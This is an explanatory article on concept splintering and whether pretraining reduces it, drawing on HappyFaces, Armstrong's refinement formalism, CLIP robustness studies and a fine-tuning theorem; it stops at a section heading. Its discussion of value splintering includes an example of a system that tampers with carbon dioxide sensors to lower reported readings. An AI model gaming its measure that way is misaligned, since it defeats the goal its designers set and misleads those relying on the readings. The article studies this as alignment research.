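# Do Large Pretrained Models Reduce Concept Splintering in Fine-Tuned Objectives?

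## What is concept splintering, and why might pretraining help?

Concept splintering is the breakdown of a concept when features that always occurred together in its training examples no longer do. A machine-learning system learns a concept such as "happy person" from a limited set of labeled examples, and usually several properties of those examples fit the labels equally well. As long as the properties occur together, the system can respond to any of them and give the same answer. When they occur separately, the answer depends on which property the system uses, and there is no way to tell from the examples which answer the designers meant. This is a central problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because designers also express goals through learned concepts.

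Developers used to train most systems from scratch for a single task, so each system learned only from that task's examples. They now usually adapt a large model that has already been trained on a large amount of general images or text. Such a model may already contain the concept the designers have in mind, but the evidence is mixed on how much this reduces splintering.

### Smiling faces with words on them

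In 2022 Aligned AI, an Oxford company, released HappyFaces, an image dataset that isolates the problem. Each image shows a face, smiling or not, with the word HAPPY or SAD written on it. In the labeled images every smiling face carries HAPPY and every non-smiling face carries SAD, so a classifier can score perfectly by using either the mouth or the letters. If it is then shown a non-smiling face with HAPPY written on it, an ordinary neural network may well answer "happy", since the letters stand out more than the expression. Networks trained on ambiguous data tend to learn the simpler concept, which *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) describes as simplicity bias and shortcut learning.

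If the designers wanted an emotion detector, the expression is the *intended feature*, the property they want the trained model to respond to. The word is then a *shortcut*, a property that predicts the label in training but isn't the one they intended. If they had wanted a text reader, the roles would swap, but the labeled images would be the same. A *conflict case* is an image for which the intended feature and the shortcut imply different labels. The labeled part of HappyFaces has no conflict cases, so it is *fully confounded data*. Waterbirds, a widely used set of bird photographs, is *partly confounded* because most waterbirds appear in front of water, but some appear in front of land.

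If the shortcut gives the wrong label for 5% of the training images, a classifier that uses only the shortcut cannot exceed 95% training accuracy. Further training pushes it away from the shortcut, possibly toward using the intended feature or memorizing the exceptions. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) removed that pressure by cutting Waterbirds and two other standard datasets down to their majority groups, such as waterbirds on water. When the shortcut always matches the label, a classifier can reach zero training error by using the shortcut alone, and collecting more data of the same kind does not rule that classifier out.

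HappyFaces requires a method to produce two classifiers, one for expression and one for text. The method gets the labeled images plus unlabeled images in all four combinations, without being told which is which. The fewer conflict cases it needs among the unlabeled images, the better. Aligned AI's own method scored 0.925 when 10% of the unlabeled images were conflict cases, and averaged 0.903 over the range from 0% to 30%. These scores are closer to the baseline than they look, because a method that returned the text classifier twice would get every word and half the faces right, for an average of 0.75. Once a method has both classifiers, a person can choose between them by labeling a single conflict case.

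So the benchmark measures whether a method can find the alternatives, but not which feature a model would have settled on by default. The hope is mostly that pretraining will improve that default.

### Models, refinements and rewards

Stuart Armstrong, who moved from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to Aligned AI, treats the faces as a toy version of a much wider problem. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he describes *model splintering* as the breakdown of the features or concepts underlying a goal when one moves to a different model of the world or a wider set of situations. When this leaves a goal, reward or preference without a clear meaning, it is *value splintering*. The remedy is *concept extrapolation*, which means extending the old concept sensibly to the new model or situations. Physicists did this with energy when they moved from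 Newton to relativity, and the concept changed but remained recognizable.

In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) argue that this breakdown is common because, outside mathematics, human concepts refer to collections of correlated features and nothing more fundamental. For example, people could once define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain reliably followed. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient up and about the next day. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart surgeons. To illustrate value splintering, they imagine a system that must lower the carbon dioxide level reported by a network of sensors. The readings match the level in the atmosphere until the system learns to tamper with the sensors.

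Armstrong also formalized the idea, and *Technical model refinement formalism* sets out the formal version compactly. A model M = (F, E, Q) has three parts. F is a set of features, E is the set of environments in which the model is supposed to hold, and Q is a probability distribution that links the features. For an ideal gas, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and amount of substance, E covers ordinary conditions, and Q is the ideal gas law.

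A second model M\* *refines* M if it covers every environment M covers and does at least as well on some combination of accuracy and simplicity. A map q takes each fine-grained environment in M\* that falls within M's scope to the corresponding coarse environment in M. For example, the van der Waals equation refines the ideal gas law by adding a feature for the volume of the molecules themselves, so a liter of nitrogen and a liter of oxygen, identical in the old model, become two different environments.

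Now take a reward R, a rule that assigns a number to each environment of M. A *refactoring* of R is a reward R\* on the new model that agrees with R wherever the old model applied:

R\*(e) = R(q(e)) for every environment e in the old territory.

The equation puts no constraint on environments outside that territory, and there the trouble starts. Armstrong borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, about a factory that sorts two kinds of object. One kind is red, cubical and smooth and does not glow in the dark. The other is blue, egg-shaped and furred, and it glows. The original reward counts red things. Three refactorings of it give these scores:

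| Object | Count red things | Count cubes | Cube + ½ smooth + ½ non-glowing − red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red smooth cube, does not glow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue furred egg, glows | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red furred egg, does not glow | 1 | 0 | −½ |

All three rules agree on everything the factory has handled so far. The rule in the last column subtracts a point for redness, the property the supervisor had in mind, but no example from the factory would reveal this. The three rules give different results for the red furred egg.

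A refinement splinters a reward when the reward has no unique *natural* refactoring, that is, when no simple extension exists or when several simple ones disagree. Without the requirement that refactorings be natural, "count red things except for this particular cube" would also qualify, and every new object would splinter every reward. Armstrong concedes that "simple" is loose and prefers to speak of degrees of splintering. Not every new feature causes splintering. For example, if some of the cubes turn out to be reddish-purple and all the eggs stay bluish, the refactorings still agree.

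Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Armstrong whether splintering happens all the time, since a wish for a high bank balance could in principle turn into a wish for a low one when the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. Armstrong agreed that it does, but said one should ignore such reversals unless something in a person's behavior hints at them, as scientists do with similarly contrived empirical hypotheses.

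What counts as simple depends on the features one starts with, though. A rule that is simple in terms of temperature may be clumsy in terms of deviation from a standard temperature, and vice versa. In the interview, Armstrong illustrates this with images of handwritten digits that show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but the images contain hundreds, since even the upper left curve of a zero is enough to tell it from a one. Splitting the features into upper and lower digits becomes useful if there are also unlabeled images of a zero above a one, while a different split becomes useful if there are images with the halves of a single digit exchanged.

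A network trained from scratch on HappyFaces has to build all its features from those images. A pretrained network may start with features for mouths, moods and printed words, so that "is smiling" becomes about as simple a rule as "has HAPPY written on it". That could make the intended feature the more likely default. It could also make the shortcut easier to use, because a network that already recognizes words has less to learn before it can exploit the text.

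### Is this only distribution shift?

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the data a system trains on and the data it later meets. Franklin and colleagues call splintering a variation on it, but one commenter on Armstrong's work thought the link was weaker. The commenter proposed that a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs will learn to go by color. It will then misclassify a white cat, but its features and probabilities will be the same as before. On this view, the classifier faces distribution shift but not splintering in the formal sense, which occurs when a learning system revises its own features.

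Armstrong replied by asking why the distinction mattered, since insights about one situation may well carry over to the other. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention, because one can guard against a change in the data by improving the environment or detecting the change, but guarding against a change in the features requires altering the learning system. The commenter granted that the options are much the same once the system is already in trouble. Armstrong said he was mainly interested in what a system could do for itself at that stage. In the AXRP interview, he puts all these cases on one continuum, from a car in a new color to a new physics.

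The commenter's point affects how we should interpret experiments. Tests of classifiers nearly always create the white-cat situation, in which the trained model stays fixed and the data change. They provide less evidence about a system whose picture of the world changes as it learns.

Another commenter asked what "splintering" adds to existing terms such as underspecification and the Rashomon effect. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance, and shows that such predictors can behave very differently in deployment. *Predicting Is Not Understanding* is even closer to splintering because it discusses features. Two image models with similar validation accuracy may disagree sharply on unfamiliar data because one relies on shape and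 the other on texture. The Rashomon effect is the existence of distinct models that perform almost equally well. Parikh (2026) attributes it to finite and noisy samples, structural causes such as unobserved variables, and limits in the training procedure.

For HappyFaces, splintering and underspecification overlap almost completely. The labeled images underspecify the classifier, and it splinters on conflict cases. Underspecification usually means that a right answer exists but the data don't determine it. Armstrong's idea of splintering also covers cases where people themselves are unsure. He separates preferences that people have but did not express in enough detail from preferences that are themselves undefined. More labels fix the first problem but not the second, because the labelers have no settled view to report. *Beyond the human training distribution* describes splintering as a move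 outside the range of situations, real or imagined, about which people have even vague preferences.

### Pretraining and how researchers measure its effects

*Pretraining* is a first, long round of training on a large, general dataset. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text. Some vision models learn to name the objects in photographs, and others, such as OpenAI's CLIP, learn to match images with their captions. This training produces a *pretrained representation*, a set of internal features that the model computes for any input.

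*Full fine-tuning* continues training on the new task and updates every parameter of the model, including the ones that compute the features. The *fine-tuned objective* is whatever the model comes to predict or pursue afterward. A *linear probe* keeps the representation fixed and trains only a simple classifier on top, which learns a weight for each existing feature. If a probe can tell smiles from non-smiles on images without misleading text, the representation contains facial expression in an easily usable form. Even then, a probe trained on faces where the written word always matches the expression can put all its weight on the word.

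*Zero-shot classification* needs no task examples. The developer writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a smiling person" and "a photo of a person who is not smiling", and a model like CLIP assigns each image to the description it matches best. The model uses no task labels, so it can't learn a confound from them, but the wording of the descriptions now has to specify the concept instead.

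Two measures recur in the evidence. One is *effective robustness*, which is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy typical of models trained from scratch that perform equally well on ordinary data. For example, suppose models trained from scratch that score 80% on ordinary photographs typically score 60% on a set of unusual ones. A pretrained model that scores 80% and 68% has an effective robustness of 8 percentage points. Another pretrained model scores 90% and 70%, but models trained from scratch that score 90% on ordinary photographs usually reach 72% on the unusual ones. Its effective robustness is minus 2 points, even though it scores higher on the unusual photographs than the first pretrained model.

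*Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, usually one made of conflict cases. Suppose a test set has 1,000 faces, of which 950 have matching words, 25 are smiling with SAD and 25 are non-smiling with HAPPY. A classifier that only reads the word gets 950 right, so its average accuracy is 95% and its worst-group accuracy is zero. A classifier that goes by expression and gets 90% of each group right scores 90% on both measures. A model can have high effective robustness and low worst-group accuracy, because unusual photographs need not contain conflict cases.

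### Three claims behind the hope

The case for pretraining depends on three claims: that the model already represents the intended concept, that fine-tuning selects that concept, and that the concept still applies in situations unlike any in the data. Each claim needs its own test because they can fail independently.

We might expect a pretrained model to have the concept already, because general data contain the conflict cases that a narrow dataset lacks. For example, the internet has plenty of images of unhappy people near cheerful words. Armstrong made a related argument on AXRP about a system rewarded on videos of happy people. The goal "produce videos of happy people" fits such data perfectly, but he said that a system with a good model of the world should also easily find the hypothesis that the reward is for actual happy humans, far more easily than hypotheses about stock prices or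 the moons of Jupiter. He strongly believed this but said he had not proved it. For image models, linear probes and zero-shot classification can test fairly directly whether the concept is present.

Even on Armstrong's account, the unwanted reading fits the training data best, so a model that has the right concept may still not select it. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman give a small demonstration in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. To recreate an old and probably invented story about a Pentagon tank detector, they fine-tuned a CLIP model on pictures of tanks on bright days and of forests without tanks on dark days. The model separated the training images perfectly, but it had learned to detect brightness. On new images with a weaker link between tanks and sunshine, it could no longer tell which had tanks, and in the random sample they show, most of the images it classified as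 tanks had none. Their own method used the same ambiguous data to produce a second classifier, which did pick out tanks. They report no accuracy figures and few technical details, so this is more an illustration than a measurement, but it shows that pretraining does not by itself prevent the shortcut. The proper test of selection is how a model behaves on conflict cases after fine-tuning, especially when the fine-tuning data contained none.

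Even a correctly chosen concept may not extend to new kinds of cases. A classifier that has learned expression and ignores the text has still learned from human faces as they are now, and the old definition of death was also correct for the cases people had met. *Concept Extrapolation*, a series that collects the main posts on the subject, mentions the extreme case of defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields. Pretraining on human text and images gives a model much of what people have already thought about unusual cases, including fictional ones. It is much less clear whether pretraining helps with cases on which people have reached no view. The claim that it does is also the hardest of the claims to test, because scoring a model requires correct labels, and nobody has them for some of these cases.

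## Are pretrained vision models more robust on unfamiliar images, and why?

Large pretrained vision models are much better than models trained from scratch at classifying drawings, objects seen from odd viewpoints, and other images that ordinary classifiers get wrong. Much of the gain arises because the web has many such images, so the pretrained models had already been trained on similar ones. Researchers found this between 2021 and 2025, mostly by retraining CLIP on altered data.

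### CLIP on sketches and renditions

In the 2010s, researchers mostly judged image classifiers by their accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with about 1.28 million labeled training images in 1,000 classes. Classifiers that did well on it often failed on pictures of the same objects in another style. In photographs, an animal's outline and the texture of its coat nearly always occur together, so a classifier can learn to use either. A pencil sketch of a dog separates the two by keeping the outline and removing the texture. It isn't a full conflict case, because the missing fur doesn't suggest another animal.

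OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, after training it on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. The announcement, OpenAI's *CLIP*, describes the training task as picking, from 32,768 randomly sampled pieces of text, the one that belongs to a given image. One network converts the image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each piece of text. Training with a *contrastive loss* moves the lists for true pairs closer together and the lists for mismatched pairs further apart. To classify an image zero-shot, CLIP chooses the class description whose list is closest to the image's.

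Used this way, CLIP matched the original ResNet-50, a well-known ImageNet classifier, without any of ImageNet's labeled images. OpenAI also reported that it closed up to 75% of the "robustness gap", the accuracy that classifiers lose when they move from ImageNet to harder images. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, later compared standard and CLIP models that use the same kind of image network. For ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, they found these accuracies:

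| Test set | Contents | Standard model | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary photographs | 76.2% | 62.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | A new set, collected in the same way | 64.3% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet-R | Art and other renditions of 200 classes | 37.7% | 68.0% |
| ObjectNet | Objects at odd angles and on random backgrounds | 32.6% | 44.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 41.1% |
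| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 2.7% | 29.4% |

CLIP trails the standard model by 14 percentage points on ImageNet itself but leads it by 16 points on sketches and 30 on renditions. The ImageNet-A result in the last row overstates CLIP's advantage, because that dataset consists of photographs chosen for having fooled a close relative of the standard model.

The advantage also did not hold for every kind of change. When Wang and colleagues altered images digitally or attacked the models with small, deliberately chosen changes, CLIP was less robust than the standard models, by 11.8% on average. It did especially badly when they wrote the name of a wrong class on each image. These names are much like the misleading words in HappyFaces.

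### Why captions were not the cause

Language was the obvious explanation for CLIP's results, because models trained on images and text together were the first to make large gains on these variants. This would have been good news for reducing splintering, since captions name the things people care about, and learning from them might have taught the model human concepts directly.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation and four others: the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, the written prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss. It compared models by effective robustness, measured against a curve fitted to ordinary ImageNet models.

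Their first experiment kept the images the same and changed only the supervision. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so the team could recover the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They trained a CLIP model on these images with the text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. The two kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

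Next they removed most of the language from a large web collection. They pretrained a network on nearly 15 million Flickr images without captions, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. This network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the variants. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions did only slightly better, with 37.9% and 19.9%.

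Three more explanations failed. Earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which rules out size alone. Fang and colleagues ran more than a hundred trials with different prompts, and none raised effective robustness more than mixing a model's answers with random guesses could. Networks trained on ImageNet with various contrastive losses gained little or nothing either. The only explanation left was the kinds of images in the training data. If so, captions help only indirectly, by letting developers gather varied images without labeling them consistently. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports the same pattern across more datasets. CLIP models pretrained on any of six large web collections are robust to these shifts, but those pretrained on ImageNet photographs with captions are not.

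The models in the ImageNet captions experiment were poor. The one trained on full captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on the sketches, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how language affects a large, accurate model. The Flickr experiment doesn't depend on it, though, and supports the same conclusion.

### Coverage or abstraction

Varied training images could make a model robust in two ways. One is *coverage*. The web contains sketches of dogs, so the model learns from them what a sketched dog looks like. The other is *abstraction*. After seeing dogs in many forms, the model may acquire a concept of a dog that doesn't depend on style, and could then recognize a dog in a style it hasn't seen.

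If pretrained models are more robust only because their training data covers more cases, pretraining reduces splintering only where the features already appear separately in web data. That includes many practical cases, such as smiles and printed words. It doesn't include combinations of features that nobody has yet photographed, drawn or described, which are mostly what Armstrong's work on value splintering is about. Pretraining would help with those only through abstraction.

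Early evidence suggested that CLIP's robustness depended at least partly on what its training data covered. OpenAI acknowledged that CLIP still generalized poorly to images its training data did not cover, such as handwritten digits, on which CLIP scored 88% and people score 99.75%. Wang and colleagues also concluded from an overlap analysis that shared data could explain at least part of CLIP's robustness on the natural variants. Measuring how much it explained required removing the overlapping images and retraining CLIP.

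In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and captions, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training images. It correctly classified about 35% of sketches with nothing similar in LAION and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

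They then made LAION no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is. Using a CLIP model's features to measure similarity, they found the ImageNet training image closest to each sketch and deleted every LAION image that was closer. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, a total that includes ImageNet and excludes LAION's internal duplicates. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, compared with 50.2% without the deletion. An ImageNet model with the same 68% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs would be expected to score only about 14% on the sketches, so about 30 points of effective robustness remained.

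The team concluded that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalize better. Their results rule out near-duplicates as the main explanation, but the training data may still have covered the kinds of images in the test. They had deleted only the images closest to particular test images, and they acknowledged that sketches of other animals and objects remained. Perhaps the model combined features learned from sketches of cats with features learned from photographs of dogs, or perhaps the data still included enough dog sketches of a slightly different kind. Distinguishing these explanations would require removing all sketches, and in 2023 the researchers thought the category too vague for that. They were unsure, for instance, whether to count a tattoo or a small sketch on an object in a photograph.

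### What happened when CLIP saw only natural images

A year later, several of the same researchers did draw the boundary, sorting images mainly by texture (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They called an image *natural* if it preserved fine-grained texture, as photographs do, and a *rendition* if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. They called collages, photographs with large stylized elements and images that were mostly text *ambiguous*.

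They labeled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used 13,000 of them to train classifiers. They picked one classifier to find natural images and another to find renditions, and set each strictly enough that 98% of the validation images it accepted were correct. They used these to sort about 200 million web images into LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million, and discarded the rest, nearly two-thirds of the total. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two styles. When they ran the classifiers on the pruned data from 2023, they found that at least 6.4% of the images, roughly 11 million, were still renditions.

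The team trained CLIP models from scratch on equally large datasets of different composition and tested them on the cleaned test sets:

| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random selection from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

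Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions falls by more than half, while accuracy on natural images stays about the same. The third row is the cleanest comparison with the first, because the team only swapped 13 million natural images for renditions, keeping the total the same. On most rendition test sets, the model that saw only natural images was about 40% as accurate as a model trained on random web images. That ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger datasets too. They present the result as a direct challenge to the 2023 paper and a refinement of Fang's conclusion, since it shows that what matters in the data is having examples in the same style as the test images.

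An accuracy of 17.8% is still far better than guessing, so a model learns something about drawings from natural images. But the filter was not perfect. If 2% of LAION-Natural is mislabeled, the dataset contains about a million images of other kinds, and a model that had never seen a rendition might do worse.

A second experiment gives better evidence of some abstraction. The team added renditions step by step to sets of natural images of different sizes, and models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. General pretraining thus seems to reduce the number of examples a model needs to learn a new separation of features, even when pretraining does not supply that separation in advance. This is useful to a developer who knows which features might stop occurring together, because a modest number of extra examples may be enough.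 It helps less when nobody has anticipated the separation.

Another part of CLIP's advantage is still unexplained. The model trained on LAION-Natural was as robust as models trained on the full mixture when the test images were natural photographs, including ObjectNet's objects at odd angles. This could be a sign of abstraction, or the model could have seen similar images in training, since LAION-Natural presumably contains plenty of overturned chairs. Nobody has removed those images and retrained the model to find out. The researchers expect other kinds of image to behave as renditions did, but so far they have tested only the boundary between natural photographs and renditions.

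### Images that the web does not contain

Instead of removing images from the training data, researchers can create test images unlike those on the web. The older standard test, ImageNet-C, applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital corruption to ImageNet photographs. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that web collections contain many blurred and badly compressed pictures, so a good score on ImageNet-C is now weak evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar images. The paper introduces six stranger distortions. Three of them rebuild the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, redraw it in short vertical lines, or cover it with small patches cut from unrelated images. The other three shift strips of the image and its colors sideways, overlay it with geometric shapes, or lighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. By a standard measure of the distance between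 image collections, the distorted images are much further from LAION than ImageNet-C is (about 70 against 40).

The task is to sort the distorted images into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair. The best model, a large pretrained network called EVA, averaged 67.5%. The best human score was 55.2%, and the average participant, who saw each image for two and a half seconds, scored 47.0%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet got 19.9%. The two multimodal chat models in the comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. Both date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

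The evidence for abstraction here is less clear than it first appears, because the results differ by type of distortion. The models recognized objects under distortions they had almost certainly never encountered, and Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become better at handling unexpected input. EVA led the best human by a wide margin on images covered in patches (53.4% against 35.7%), which hide more than 90% of the object at the highest intensity. The researchers think the models succeed there partly by using the visible background, a classic shortcut that can let a model be right without seeing much of the object. On the mosaics, which replace every part of the picture with misleading detail, the best human outscored every model in the published results, with 58.0% against 53.6% for the best model.

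Models also make different mistakes from people. Li and colleagues measured whether the two fail on the same images, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. No family of models scored much above 0.4. If the models had learned the same concept of a dog as people, one would expect more overlap.

Pretraining on web images doesn't guarantee an advantage when the test images really are new. A medium-sized network pretrained on an enlarged version of ImageNet, with human labels, averaged 47.1%, while two CLIP models of similar size pretrained on LAION scored 36.4% and 42.3%. The networks differ in design, so these scores don't isolate the effect of web pretraining.

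Tests like this are getting harder to build. *OODBench* (2026) describes the line between familiar and unfamiliar data as ill-defined for models trained on images and text at this scale. It rejects the older practice of calling data unfamiliar when its category was missing from training.

The evidence best supports the view that pretraining reduces splintering in proportion to how often its data show the intended feature without the shortcut. A developer who wants an emotion detector can check for such examples fairly easily by searching a public collection such as LAION for unhappy faces near cheerful words. For the carbon dioxide sensors in Franklin and colleagues' example, the developer would need records of an AI system tampering with the readings, and a search would probably find few. Even if the pretraining data include many relevant examples, biased fine-tuning data can still lead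 a model to use the shortcut.

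## When does the pretrained starting point decide what fine-tuning learns?

The pretrained starting point matters most when the fine-tuning examples fit several concepts equally well, because the model then tends to keep its initial preference among them. But if the examples favor a shortcut even slightly, enough training can remove an initial preference for the intended feature. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) proves a version of this for a very simple classifier and reports a similar pattern in large vision models.

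### A theorem about starting weights

The classifier is logistic regression, a common choice for a linear probe. It represents each input as a list of numbers x, one per feature, and has a weight for each feature, listed in w. An input's score, w·x, is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The classifier predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative, and its probability for +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). Training minimizes the logistic loss, the sum of log(1 + e^(−y(w·x))) over the training examples, where y is an example's label. It uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that each reduce the loss.

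The theorem has two conditions. The training inputs must lie in a subspace W with fewer dimensions than there are features, which happens when some features never vary or always vary together. The loss must also have a minimum, instead of falling forever as the weights grow. With a suitable step size, gradient descent then converges to

final weights = w_data + w_untouched.

Here w_data lies in W and depends only on the training data, while w_untouched is the part of the starting weights perpendicular to W.

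The proof uses the fact that in gradient descent, each example changes the weights by a multiple of its own input. Every step therefore lies in W and leaves the part of the weights perpendicular to W unchanged. Within W, the loss has a single minimum, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point. So pretraining cannot affect the final classifier's answers on inputs in W, but it can affect its answers on all other inputs.

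For example, suppose a factory classifier has two features, shape (+1 for a cube, −1 for an egg) and color (+1 for red, −1 for blue), and its designers want it to sort by shape. In fully confounded data, every object is a red cube, (1, 1), or a blue egg, (−1, −1). If 10% of the labels are wrong, the classifier fits best when it is 90% confident in each prediction, which requires its two weights to add up to ln 9, or about 2.20. Any split of that sum between shape and color fits the data equally well.

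Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent divides the weight equally between the two features. A pretrained classifier that already relies on shape might start at (2, 0). This is the sum of (1, 1), which lies in the direction of the data, and (1, −1), which is perpendicular to it. Training changes the (1, 1) to (1.10, 1.10) and keeps the (1, −1), so the final weights are (2.10, 0.10).

| Fine-tuning data | Starting weights (shape, color) | Final weights | Answer on a blue cube |
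|---|---|---|---|
| Fully confounded | (0, 0) | (1.10, 1.10) | Tie |
| Fully confounded | (2, 0) | (2.10, 0.10) | Follows shape |
| Fully confounded | (0, 2) | (0.10, 2.10) | Follows color |
| Partly confounded | Any | (2.20, 2.94) | Follows color |

A blue cube, (1, −1), is a conflict case, and its score is the shape weight minus the color weight. In the second row the score is 2, the same as before fine-tuning, which gives 88% confidence in the cube label. The score stays the same no matter how many red cubes and blue eggs the classifier trains on.

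The example includes wrong labels to satisfy the second condition. If every label were correct, as in HappyFaces, the loss would have no minimum and the sum of the two weights would keep growing. But each step would still add the same amount to both weights, so the difference between them, which determines the answer on conflict cases, would not change.

The last row of the table describes a factory that also has some blue cubes and red eggs. Shape matches the label 90% of the time and color 95%, with independent errors. The inputs now span both dimensions, so no part of the starting weights is perpendicular to them. Gradient descent ends at weights of ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for shape and ln 19 ≈ 2.94 for color from any start, even one that relied heavily on shape. The blue cube's score is −0.75, so the classifier classifies it by color. That is the better choice judged by the training labels, because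 color matches the label in 68% of the 14% of objects where shape and color disagree.

The theorem describes the end of training, which can take a long time to reach. If only one object in a thousand is a blue cube or a red egg, gradient descent changes the difference between the weights several hundred times more slowly than their sum. A developer who stops early may get a classifier that still has most of its starting preference, although further training would remove it.

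### In-support and out-of-support shifts

Deep networks have no equally simple subspace, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues turned the theorem into a looser, testable rule. They call a distribution shift *in-support* if any input from the new setting could reasonably have come from the training distribution, and *out-of-support* if some inputs could not. Suppose 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. If these proportions reverse in the new setting, the shift is in-support, because the training set already had some outdoor cats and indoor dogs. A shift to night photographs is out-of-support if the training set had only daytime ones. The rule predicts that pretraining improves robustness only to out-of-support shifts.

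They tested it on four shifts made by altering ImageNet:

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | Random tints | In-support |
| Label shift | 500 of the 1,000 classes make up 20% of the images | The same 500 classes make up 80% | In-support |
| Unseen tint | No added tint | Random tints | Out-of-support |
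| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

They fine-tuned CLIP and a second pretrained network in several ways, and compared both with a network of the same design trained from scratch. The pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness on the unseen tints and the flipped images, but close to none on the spurious tint and the label shift. Pretraining can still be useful without effective robustness, because a pretrained model can be more accurate overall.

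The pattern also appeared in shifts that nobody had designed to test it. The team compared 55 pretrained models, fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 trained on ImageNet from scratch. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion images with text. Some pretrained models had large effective robustness on sketches, but none exceeded 1.80% on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's.

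A few images in a sketch dataset look like photographs, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell each new dataset from ImageNet and used it to separate familiar-looking images from unfamiliar, or out-of-support, ones. Pretraining helped much more with the unfamiliar sketches and renditions, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater difficulty. Only 162 of about 50,900 sketches and 588 of 30,000 renditions were familiar. In ImageNet-V2, the classifier labeled 8,080 of the 10,000 photographs unfamiliar, yet pretraining barely helped with them. The researchers suggest that these photographs are harder and not really different in kind. That is plausible, but it means that an out-of-support label doesn't by itself guarantee that pretraining will help.

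### Sixty-four photographs of women

In their most practical experiment, they fine-tuned CLIP to tell blond hair from other hair in CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so gender is a shortcut and blond men are rare conflict cases. CLIP started as a zero-shot classifier with the class names "blond" and "non-blond". After fine-tuning, its worst-group accuracy was little better than expected of a model trained from scratch with the same overall accuracy. As in the partly confounded factory, the fine-tuning data overrode a reasonable starting point.

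They then fine-tuned the same model on just 64 images, all of women. Half were CelebA photographs, and the other half were copies in which an image-editing model had changed only the hair color, between blond and brown or black. Each face appeared once with each label, so hair color was the only useful feature. The resulting model was accurate overall and much more robust than the one fine-tuned on all of CelebA. Networks trained from scratch on edited pairs were also robust relative to their accuracy, but far less accurate, even with many more examples.

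Since the 64 images include no men, the model had to extend what it learned to them, and pretrained models did this better than models trained from scratch. A balanced set of 64 unedited photographs of women also worked, though less well. The experiment used more than 64 labels in total, because the team chose its training settings by averaging over 32 such sets, drawn from a pool of 16,000 original and edited images. Still, the experiment suggests that a small, carefully balanced dataset can specify the concept and pretraining can extend it to other kinds of people. In a separate test on satellite images, pretraining corrected largely different errors from those corrected by retraining the last layer on balanced data.

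### Why pretraining has most influence on fully confounded data

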